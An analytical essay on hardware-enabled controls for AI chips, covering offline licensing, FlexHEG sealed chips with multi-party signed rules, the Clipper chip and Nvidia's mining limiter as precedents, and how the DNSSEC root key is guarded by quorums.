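Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and on 5 August it went further in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Jiahui Huang's *Nvidia Reiterates Its Chips Don’t Have Back Doors* notes that a Chinese version appeared on WeChat. Chinese state media were not satisfied. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reports that the People's Daily wanted "convincing security proofs", and that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state media, alleged that a hardware backdoor could shut the chips down.

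Both sides could have been partly right. No public evidence showed a kill switch in the H20, and it was odd to call the technology "mature" when it had no known prototype. But Petrie had argued a year earlier that a firmware update could add licensing to chips already sold. If that is correct, Nvidia had most of the parts for a kill switch without having built one, although owners would still have had to install the update. Proving that a chip has no hidden circuit is also very difficult. Petrie proposes audits in which experts take chips apart and compare them with the design. These might help, but Nvidia would have to show the design to Chinese inspectors.

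Nvidia argues in its post that built-in controls would be wrong even if the government asked for them. It says a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and that buyers would stop trusting American technology. It cites the Clipper chip as a warning and compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake. It also lists uses of its processors, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar and casino machines.

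The list is broader than the proposals, which cover powerful data-centre chips but not the chips in casino machines. Nvidia's objection to "secret" backdoors also doesn't fit the design well, because Petrie has published it and an owner would know about the licences. The single point of failure is a real problem, and the parking-brake comparison is fair. Offline licensing is stricter than the comparison suggests in one way, because the brake would come on by itself unless the dealer sent a new code every week.

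Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that Nvidia is attacking something they haven't proposed. The CAIS Action Fund says that software for location checks could not slow or disable a chip, which would carry on working even after someone had moved it. It also quotes Nvidia's own post, which accepts "software features, controlled by the user". This is a good defence of location checks, but it doesn't help offline licensing, which exists to make chips stop. (The AI Kill Switch Act is a separate matter. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut those systems down.)

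The case for licensing has to rest on other arguments. Petrie responds to Nvidia's security worry by arguing that safeguards for the signing key can make theft or loss unlikely. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that if the US could deactivate diverted chips, it might have less reason to extend export controls to countries like Malaysia, so Nvidia could keep selling there. They add that governments would need to be extremely confident in the mechanism before relaxing existing controls. The system has no prototype, so nobody can offer that confidence.

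Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states will not accept that one foreign government can turn off their computers. Some proposals would require several countries to agree before a chip is disabled, but Ansari found none that worked this out in detail. Even if three governments had to agree, a Malaysian hospital group that rents Fellgate's chips would still depend on decisions made abroad.

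Nvidia's position has moved a little since 2025, when it accepted optional software but opposed built-in hardware controls. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Huang acknowledged to the Senate on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China, and offered Fleet Intelligence as part of the solution. Nvidia is now making the software compulsory for foreign cloud companies, which makes "controlled by the user" a less accurate description of the software.

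China's objections may also carry less commercial weight than before. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October. Nobody sells a chip that needs a new licence every week, so buyers elsewhere have not had to decide whether they would accept one.

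## Sealed chips whose rules several parties control

With offline licensing, a single authority can stop a chip by withholding a file. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal for chips that obey only rules that several governments, possibly rivals, have signed together. David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came up with the idea. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for sensors that would disable the chip if somebody tampered with it. ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, which opens with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, James Petrie, also designed the licensing schemes described above.

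### A guard processor in a sealed case

The design pairs an AI chip with a small computer called the guarantee processor and encloses both in a sealed case. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer to put the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. There it can check each job and block any that break the rules, even if the AI chip itself cannot be trusted.

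Suppose the rules forbid training runs of more than 10^26 operations. One chip's activity doesn't show how large a run is, because each chip does only part of the computation. So each guarantee processor keeps a log of how many operations every chip has contributed, and attaches the log to any data it sends.

The log needs a separate entry for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed on only a running total, B would send back 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips the log takes up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data the chips exchange anyway.

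A developer could try to cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore delay large amounts of outside data for about three months unless an auditor had inspected it. Reaching 10^27 operations would then take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting (they say 30).

There are some rules that no processor can enforce. For example, a model that searches software for security holes does the same work whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them. Partly for this reason, Petrie and colleagues gave up Dalrymple's original hope of a chip that enforced every rule by itself, without any authority needing to know its location. They expect inspectors to visit, at least at first, and inspectors need a registry to find the chips.

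The case protects the guarantee processor from the chip's owner. Its walls can have a fine conductive mesh embedded in them. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers a circuit that wipes the secret keys and can also ruin the chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. A battery keeps the sensors running if the chip is unplugged. If inspectors visit regularly, a case that merely shows signs of tampering may be enough, but the self-destruct mechanism matters when a government might openly quit an agreement and start opening cases.

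Heat and repairs make the case hard to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the walls must let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. Faulty chips also cannot be removed once the case is sealed. At the 5% annual failure rate that CNAS assumed, a sealed rack of 72 chips would lose three or four a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares.

### Two rivals and two signatures

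Suppose two rival states, Arden and Belmar, each have a million sealed chips. The factory has put both states' public keys into every guarantee processor. The current rules, version 7, allow training runs of up to 10^26 operations and expire on 31 March, when any chip without newer rules stops. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives three months as an example of how long rules could last. Without an expiry date, owners could ignore updates they disliked.

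In February, Arden proposes version 8, which lowers the limit to 10^25. Engineers in both states read the code, compile it themselves and confirm that they get the same digest. If both governments sign, a chip that receives the file verifies the signatures from two different listed signers and installs it. If Belmar refuses, every chip rejects version 8, including Arden's own, even if Arden signs twice.

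31 March is approaching, and two million chips will stop unless the states agree on something. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the signers, such as a majority, extend the current version. That doesn't help here, because there are only two signers and a majority would require both.

If an extension needs both signatures, either state can threaten to shut down both states' AI industries by refusing to sign. The threat is most dangerous from a state that has secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips, since only its rival's chips would stop. If an extension needs only one signature, the chips can keep running when one state refuses, but Belmar could sign version 8 in public and then secretly extend version 7 for a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that version 8 existed.

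Chips could attest to the version they are running, but Belmar might claim that 5,000 of them had gone missing in transit. Each state could also keep its signing key inside a sealed processor that refuses to sign two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details. The one-signature extension still seems the less harmful option, because intelligence agencies can look for a hidden data centre, whereas a shutdown would affect every user at once.

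Another way to limit the harm from a deadlock is a permanent set of fallback rules, which would let small clusters and pre-approved models keep running after the main rules expire. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model while the parties negotiated. But owners could always return to the fallback rules, so if those rules had a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

### Locking a model to approved chips

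The same hardware can control where a trained model goes. Al Ramiah and colleagues include "model locking" among the technical controls for their Compute Pause Button. In the FlexHEG version, the weights leave the sealed cases only in encrypted form, and a third party decides which other chips may decrypt them.

Suppose Fellgate trains a model in Norway and wants to run it on 500 sealed chips in Portugal.

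1. The guarantee processors in Norway send the approving body a list of the 500 device identities.
2. If it agrees, the body returns a signed certificate and the public keys of those 500 chips.
3. Each processor in Norway makes up a random key and encrypts its share of the weights with it.
4. It then encrypts that random key separately for each approved chip, using the chip's public key, and sends everything to Portugal.

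Anyone who intercepts the traffic gets only scrambled numbers, and so does any chip that is not on the list. Approval could require several signatures, so that Arden and Belmar would both have to agree before a powerful model left its cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

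Locking could also make developers more willing to share their models. A country without a leading model could run someone else's in private, and the developer would know that nobody there could copy the weights or remove the safeguards. But a thief may need to defeat only one chip to get the weights, while an attacker who wants to train a forbidden model has to defeat thousands.

### Does sharing the off-switch make it acceptable?

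Supporters argue that countries object to an off-switch mainly because one rival would control it, and that requiring several signatures would prevent that rival from using it alone. They add that everyone could check that the chips accept commands only from the agreed signers, and that states would have good reason to keep to the agreement.

China's reaction to the H20 fits the view that states fear a rival's control. But Petrie and colleagues accept that states could also see binding international rules as violating their sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one signature, which would give them a veto as a group but not individually.

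If all the states must sign new rules, no state can impose a restriction alone, but if they must all sign a chip's operating licence, each one has an off-switch. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that a licence from any one of the major states should be enough, so that a chip stops only when all of them refuse. This protects owners well, but it also means that a smuggler needs a licence from only one friendly government to keep a chip running.

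If the rules need only a majority's approval, most of the signers could collude to slow down a type of chip that one country relies on, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. The rules would then be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant signer wanted, and they might change too slowly to keep up with AI.

The claim that everyone can check the chips looks weaker. Publishing the design helps experts check the software and circuits, but they can still miss a deliberate flaw, especially in the physical case, where the science is less developed. Aarne and Petrie point to old suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They think a distrustful state might accept only a new design in which rival experts had justified every choice to each other.

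Even a perfect design doesn't guarantee that the factory built the chip as specified. Aarne and Petrie propose putting observers from each bloc in the factories and testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Ten doctored devices would be more than enough to steal a model, but the sample would have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

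Each bloc could instead supply its own guarantee processor, with the chip working only when the two agree. But this would again give each bloc an off-switch, because either could build its processor to disagree on command. Three processors from three suppliers would be safer, since two could outvote the third.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid the problem by leaving the chips unmodified. They would tap every data cable into and out of a data centre and record digests of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any digest and have a neutral facility check it. This would catch violations only afterwards, but it would not add a control over the chips that the parties could fight over.

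A sealed chip can also destroy itself by mistake. If 0.1% of cases gave a false alarm each year, Fellgate would lose about 20 of its 20,000 chips a year, worth $800,000 at $40,000 each. That loss is small compared with the 1,000 or so chips that would fail anyway. A design fault that set off thousands of cases during the same heatwave would be much worse, and the owner would struggle to prove that it had not tampered with them.

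Aarne and Petrie use a simple two-state model to examine whether states would keep to the deal. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning an all-out AI race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to cheat otherwise wins with probability p, then cheating is worth W × (1 − d) × p. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, cheating is the better choice only if p is above 74%. With W at 2 and the same d, the threshold falls to 56%. These inputs are little more than guesses, so the model shows only that such a deal could be stable.

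The model also gives a reason to doubt shared rules in particular. If two states only verify each other's chip use, both can drop out as soon as one cheats. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that gets around them can race ahead while its rival's chips still obey, which raises p. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. Rival states may therefore have the least reason to trust the version of FlexHEG with the strongest shared control.

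### Cost, timetable and prototypes

Nobody knows what it would cost to break into a sealed AI chip. The closest existing products are small security modules that protect secret keys. Petrie and Aarne count four from IBM and Private Machines on sale with the top US rating for physical protection, and know of no public break of any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current protective cases, but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

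If that cost were $50,000 a chip, freeing 10,000 chips from the rules would cost $500 million, but stealing a valuable model might cost only $50,000. A software flaw would be worse, because an attacker could find it once and use it on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) made a related point about FlexHEG, that existing protections have limits when an attacker has unlimited time with the hardware.

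Petrie and Aarne estimate that development would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the four main projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. They suggest that buyers might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with strong government backing. On a $40,000 chip, that is $400 to $8,000. These are targets, though, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic goes through a guard processor.

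The existing prototypes cover only parts of the design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, without meeting all the security requirements. Donors including the investor Jaan Tallinn funded further feasibility work through a grant round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). A team listed in the PL Network directory has since shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum. A job advertisement by jonathan h describes TamperSec, a start-up that develops sealed cases for AI hardware.

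Another prototype measures a chip's power use, which is hard to fake without altering the hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this approach to a real Nvidia H200, including cases in which training was hidden among work declared as serving users. Such measurements could help verify what a chip is doing, but they do not stop anyone from opening the case.

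Ansari gives FlexHEG the same "requires R&D" rating as hardware off-switches. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable. They think the network card, which connects chips to the rest of the data centre, is the most promising part for outside developers to modify, and Amazon already fits its own cards. If integration proved easy, they thought a firmware update or added parts could be in use within two to four years. Building the guard into the chip itself would be more secure, but they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. If a chip maker started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

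## Two earlier controls built into chips: the Clipper chip and Nvidia's mining limiter

Nobody has yet sold an AI chip that stops working without a licence or accepts only jointly signed rules, but two older controls did reach customers. The US government's Clipper chip, announced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls but let police decrypt them with keys split between two federal agencies. Nvidia's mining limiter, used from 2021 to 2022, made some graphics cards slower at mining cryptocurrency. Neither is still in use, so it is possible to see what went wrong.

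### How two agencies shared Clipper's keys

Every Clipper chip had a serial number and its own permanent 80-bit secret key. Anyone with that key could decrypt every call made with the chip. To keep any one agency from having this power, the government gave one part of each key to NIST, in the Commerce Department, and the other to an office of the Treasury. It called this arrangement key escrow.

Suppose a chip's key is 1011. A computer picks a random first part, say 0110, and compares it with the key digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. The result, 1101, is the second part. Comparing the two parts in the same way gives back 1011. An official who has only 0110 knows nothing about the key, because all 16 four-digit keys are still possible. Cutting an 80-bit key in half would have been much weaker, because each agency would have had only 40 digits left to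 guess, or about a trillion possibilities instead of a trillion trillion.

Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), describe the full procedure. Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government, so neither was a neutral observer. In mid-1994 it worked like this:

1. Before each batch of chips, both agencies generated secret random numbers and saved them on floppy disks. Their officers carried the disks to a secure facility in numbered packages that would show signs of tampering.
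2. A workstation mixed the two agencies' numbers to make a key for each chip, and a machine programmed about 120 chips an hour. An officer from each agency had to be present. If either needed to step out, everyone had to leave, and it took both officers to unlock the room again.
3. The workstation split each key and encrypted both parts. Each agency took home four copies of its own part and divided them between two storage sites, in safes that needed two people to open.
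4. When police tapped a line and heard an encrypted call, a special computer read the chip's serial number from data sent with the call.
5. The police sent both agencies a certificate with the serial number, the legal basis and duration of the wiretap, and the serial number of the computer that would decrypt the calls. A government lawyer had to confirm that the wiretap was authorised.
6. Two officers from each agency took their disks to the police by hand, checked the computer's serial number and loaded the two parts. The computer combined them without displaying the key.
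7. When the wiretap ended, the police erased the key and sent confirmation to both agencies. If no confirmation arrived, the agencies had to alert the Justice Department.

This was real dual control, since neither agency could decrypt a call alone. But both relied on the same certificate, so a false certificate that convinced NIST would probably have convinced the Treasury too. Every key also briefly existed whole on the workstation in step 2. The officers ran a program to erase the key afterwards, but they could not see everything the software did. If somebody had tampered with that software to keep a copy, the safes and couriers would not have protected the keys.

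The government planned to replace the couriers with encrypted network links, so that police could decrypt a call within two hours of sending a valid certificate. But the links would also have made it easier to release many keys at once.

### Why Clipper failed

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use Clipper's encryption that left the government unable to decrypt the messages. NIST (1994) replied that the technology met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary. Denning and Smid thought the attack was impractical for live phone calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law now cites the flaw to argue against the Chip Security Act, but describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor, which is close to the opposite of what Blaze found.

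Clipper also sold badly. AT&T was the only company that made a finished product with the chip, a box that plugged into a telephone. The company had planned to use ordinary encryption, but the government persuaded it to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a large number of the boxes. AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of them by early 1996, some without a Clipper chip, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Blaze's caption to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* describes the government as the only major customer, with most of the units it bought left unopened in storage for over ten years.

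The boxes cost over $1,000 each, but the chip itself initially cost $26 with the keys programmed in, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. Blaze (2011) argues in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the market would have rejected Clipper even without the flaw, because encryption was becoming software that cost almost nothing to copy. Criminals also had little reason to buy a phone that the police had announced they could tap.

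The government could offer manufacturers easier exports. A company needed an arms-export licence to sell other strong encryption abroad, but could export Clipper products to most buyers after an initial review. This was not enough to create a market, and by the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules and given up on key escrow.

The National Research Council was more worried about the key-holders. NIST and the Treasury both answered to the President, so an improper presidential order could have reached both. The Treasury also had a conflict of interest, because its own investigators could conduct wiretaps. The Council pointed out that a key could be split among more holders, for example so that any three out of five could rebuild it. Two holders could then lose their parts without blocking access, and two corrupt holders could not rebuild the key alone. But each extra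 approval required makes access slower, and spreading a fixed security budget over more holders could leave each one easier to steal from.

Later expert reports were harsher. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They concluded that key escrow on the scale governments wanted would be very costly and make users much less secure. Many of the same people repeated the warning in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015).

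Clipper is weak evidence for or against that warning, because it never reached that scale. When Denning and Smid wrote their article, the agencies had not yet released any keys for a real wiretap. The design had a flaw and the key-holders were too close to each other, but the lack of buyers seems to have mattered most.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because other people wanted them for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded users for doing huge numbers of calculations. On 18 February, Nvidia announced a response in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The driver (the software that operates the card) for its new RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February, would check for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia also launched separate cards for miners.

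The limit lasted less than a month before Nvidia accidentally broke it. In March the company released a test driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter's code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the cards accepted the driver because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but people who already had copies could keep using them because the driver had no expiry date. The effect was limited because this version ran on Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

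Nvidia's repair applied only to new cards, so those sold earlier could still use the faulty driver. RTX 3060s that left the factory from mid-May could not use drivers older than a corrected version released on 29 April. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guesses that Nvidia did this by blowing one or two fuses in each chip, which would be the same kind of rollback protection that Petrie's firmware licences need.

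Nvidia then extended the limit to three faster models, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling said that the company's partners would label the limited cards "Lite Hash Rate" so that buyers could tell them from the older, unlimited ones. Cards of those models that people already owned kept their full speed.

On 23 February 2022 Nvidia discovered that hackers had broken into its network. The group, Lapsus$, said it had stolen a terabyte of data and threatened to publish it unless Nvidia removed the limiter. Nvidia refused, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* (2022) reports that the group claimed to have the limiter's source code and offered to sell a program that would bypass it. Nvidia confirmed the theft of employee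 credentials and proprietary information, but did not confirm the group's claims about the source code and the bypass program.

The leaked files included two of the certificates that Nvidia used to sign its software. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, and criminals used the stolen ones to make malware look like Nvidia's software, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. There is no sign that anyone used the certificates to defeat the limiter. An expiry date gives no protection if the computer checking the signature ignores the date, and the same would be true of a time-limited licence for an AI chip.

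The limiter became pointless on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. About a month later, Nvidia removed the limit in driver 522.25 without mentioning the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* reports that a new Linux driver also removed the limit.

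By then miners had found ways around most or all of the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a closely related currency and measured 75 million calculations a second with an older driver and just over 103 million with the new one. The older driver therefore allowed about 73% of full speed, not half. But TechPowerUp quoted a card owner whose speed did double, so the effect probably depended on the mining software.

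The limiter failed mainly in software. Nvidia's release process failed to stop the faulty driver, and miners later learned to bypass the limiter's checks. The hardware worked as far as anyone knows, including the fuses on the new cards, if Smith is right about them. Whether the limiter helped gamers is less clear. In a comment under the April article, Smith expected the revised RTX 3060s to be just as scarce and expensive as before.

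### What carries over to AI chips

The limiter's task was harder than that of an on-off licence because it had to distinguish mining from games and other legitimate work, and miners could look for ways to evade detection. Petrie's licences only count clock cycles, so the chip does not need to detect what kind of work it is doing. Any rule that treats training differently from other uses would bring the problem back.

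The faulty driver is a much closer precedent. It was flawed but genuinely signed, and a release like that could also undo Petrie's firmware licensing. It could not undo the security blocks, because their check is in the circuit itself. Requiring a second person to sign each release would help only if that person tested whether the licensing check still worked.

AI chips have fewer owners than gaming cards. When a gamer finds a way around a limit, thousands of strangers can download it the same day. Large cloud companies have too much to lose to try bypassing a limit, but smugglers don't, and they have much more to gain than gamers. The shell company in Malaysia paid $120 million for its chips, so a $1 million bypass would have added less than 1% to the bill. By comparison, an RTX 3060 with its mining limit removed earned its owner about $5 a day.

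Even when there are only a few manufacturers, they also may not know who their customers are. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

Licensed AI chips would share only part of Clipper's sales problem. A phone user who disliked Clipper could turn to software, but a company that dislikes licensed AI chips would have to find one of the few alternative factory-made chips. BIS can also make the controls a condition of export, whereas private buyers were free to ignore Clipper. Foreign buyers would still be a problem, and they are the main target of the AI chip controls. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were very unlikely to buy Clipper products for their own secure communications once the US had announced that it could listen in.

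The need for a control is better established for AI chips than it was for encryption. Hardly anyone now denies that people are smuggling the chips, whereas Blaze notes that in 2010 US investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence.

Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning about "centralized vulnerabilities", and offline licensing could be more vulnerable in this way than Clipper was. Someone with both parts of a Clipper key could listen to one phone, while a stolen licensing key could unlock every chip that accepts it. An interruption would also do more harm under licensing. If NIST and the Treasury had closed for a month, the police could not have started decrypting calls from new suspects, but every phone would have kept working. If licensing were interrupted for that long, chips on weekly licences would stop working.

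The mining limiter met neither of the conditions that Nvidia set for software features in 2025, which were that they be optional and under the user's control. It was not a kill switch, because it only slowed one kind of work and Nvidia announced it. But Nvidia was willing to restrict what customers did with cards they had paid for when it saw a business reason. The company could also end the restriction without asking anyone, which is an argument for requiring any control on AI chips by law instead of leaving it to the company.

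Neither case provides much evidence about owners who attack the hardware itself, since the best-known failures did not require anyone to open a chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they had defeated attestation on current server processors, using physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, about 2% of what the shell company paid for each chip. Several proposals for AI chips rely on attestation, and a smuggler would have the physical access needed for such an attack unless something like FlexHEG's sealed cases prevented it.

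## Guarding the master key: the internet's root ceremony and three failures

Under offline licensing, whoever controls the regulator's signing key decides which AI chips run. Nobody has had to guard such a key yet, but engineers have guarded a comparable one for the internet since 2010 and publish almost everything about how they do it.

### The root key ceremony

The domain name system (DNS) converts names like example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for .com, .nl and every other ending. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. These signatures all lead back to one master key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the key under a contract with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, and publishes the rules under an older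 name, IANA.

The master key signs very little. The US company Verisign signs the root zone with its own keys, and about every three months PTI uses the master key to sign Verisign's keys for the next quarter. A chip-licensing authority could likewise keep its master key in a safe and use it only to approve lesser keys, which would sign the thousands of licences a second.

PTI has two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. At each site, one safe holds the hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that contain the key and never connect to a network. A second safe holds the smartcards that activate the modules, each in its own deposit box. Seven volunteers per site, called crypto officers, have the keys to the deposit boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module, and they must come from separate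 organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out who does what:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the room together, since neither may be there alone. Staff escort everyone else.
2. Two other staff members open the safes. Each knows the combination of only one.
3. Three crypto officers open their deposit boxes. Each box needs the officer's key and a second key that the administrator holds.
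4. The participants check the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags, and the three cards go into the module one at a time.
5. A Verisign representative reads out the digest of the company's request, so that everyone can compare it with the file on the signing computer. Alternatively, software checks the request against the previous one.
6. The module signs the request. The administrator then switches it off, and everything goes back into the safes in new sealed bags.

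PTI streams the ceremony live. For the latest one, on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides footage from three cameras, the annotated script, the computers' logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. Outsiders can use these to check that nobody added an extra signature while the cameras were recording.

All the smartcards have the same PIN, 11223344, which appears in the published policy, so the protection comes from controlling access to the cards, which PTI keeps in its own building. The procedure lets staff force a box open if an officer loses the key. Enough PTI employees acting together could presumably drill three boxes and activate the module with no officer present. The three-of-seven rule does not prevent this, though the cameras and auditors make it hard to hide.

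### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, PTI was replacing a lock at El Segundo when one of the safes would not open. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020) explains that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move. Drilling took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it triggered the lock's defences against burglars.

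The ceremony was scheduled to start at 21:00 UTC on 12 February, according to *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020). It started 76 hours late, at 01:00 on 16 February, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). DNSSEC kept working because PTI was signing keys for a quarter that only began in April. PTI could also have moved the ceremony to Culpeper.

Chips on weekly licences would have had much less slack. Petrie's example licence lasts 163 hours. If a regulator could issue no licences for 76 hours, about 47% of the chips (76/163) would have stopped, assuming they held no spare licences and renewed on different days.

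Two months later the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Four of them transferred their credentials to PTI staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony while the officers watched remotely. This was a sensible way to keep the internet running, but it meant the quorum at that ceremony was barely independent of PTI. Domain Incite (2020) reported that DNSSEC checks would have started failing in July 2020 without a ceremony. PTI signed nine months of keys instead of three to avoid meeting again soon.

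Signing ahead has its own risk, since a thief could steal the signatures for later months. PTI normally makes each signature valid for at most 21 days, and no signature may expire more than 180 days into the future. It kept the right to sign further ahead in an emergency, but it must keep the later signatures locked away until closer to their use.

### How many key-holders

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting any one holder's key, whether by robbery, bribery or hacking, and each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed. Suppose also that all these events are independent. With a single holder, there is a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of lock-out.

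If two holders must sign, the thief needs both keys, so the chance of theft falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But either holder's absence now blocks signing, and the chance that at least one is absent is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

With a quorum of two out of three, the thief needs at least two keys. There are three ways to get exactly two, each with a probability of 0.05² × 0.95, and one way to get all three, with a probability of 0.05³. The total is about 0.7%. A lock-out also requires two absences, so its probability is the same.

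A k-of-n quorum is compromised if k keys are stolen and unusable if n − k + 1 holders are absent. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of a given event, theft or absence, the chance that it happens to at least m of the n holders is the sum of C(n, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(n − i) for every i from m to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of theft | Chance of lock-out |
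|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |

PTI uses both of the last two. Activating a module takes three of seven people, which makes a lock-out very unlikely but theft easier, and the safes and guards are there to compensate. Rebuilding the key that decrypts the backups takes five of a different seven people, who keep their shares in places such as bank deposit boxes around the world. PTI does not control those places, so a higher threshold makes sense.

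The low lock-out figure for three of seven assumes that PTI can call on all seven officers, but a ceremony can go ahead with fewer. If PTI invited only three and each had a 5% chance of being absent, about 14% of ceremonies would fail. If it invited four, the failure rate would be 1.4%. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says PTI always tries to have at least four.

The risk also depends on the period the 5% covers. If it is an annual risk and stolen keys stay valid, a thief can collect them over several years. After five years, each holder has a 23% chance of having lost a key, and the chance that the thief has at least three of the five is about 8%, compared with 0.1% after one year.

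Holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares of a key. Take a quorum of two out of three in which the secret is 7. Draw a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, and give the three holders its heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can extend their line back to the start and find the 7. One holder alone cannot, because a line through a single point can start anywhere. (Real systems use remainders after division by a huge prime number, so that a share gives no hint of the secret's size.)

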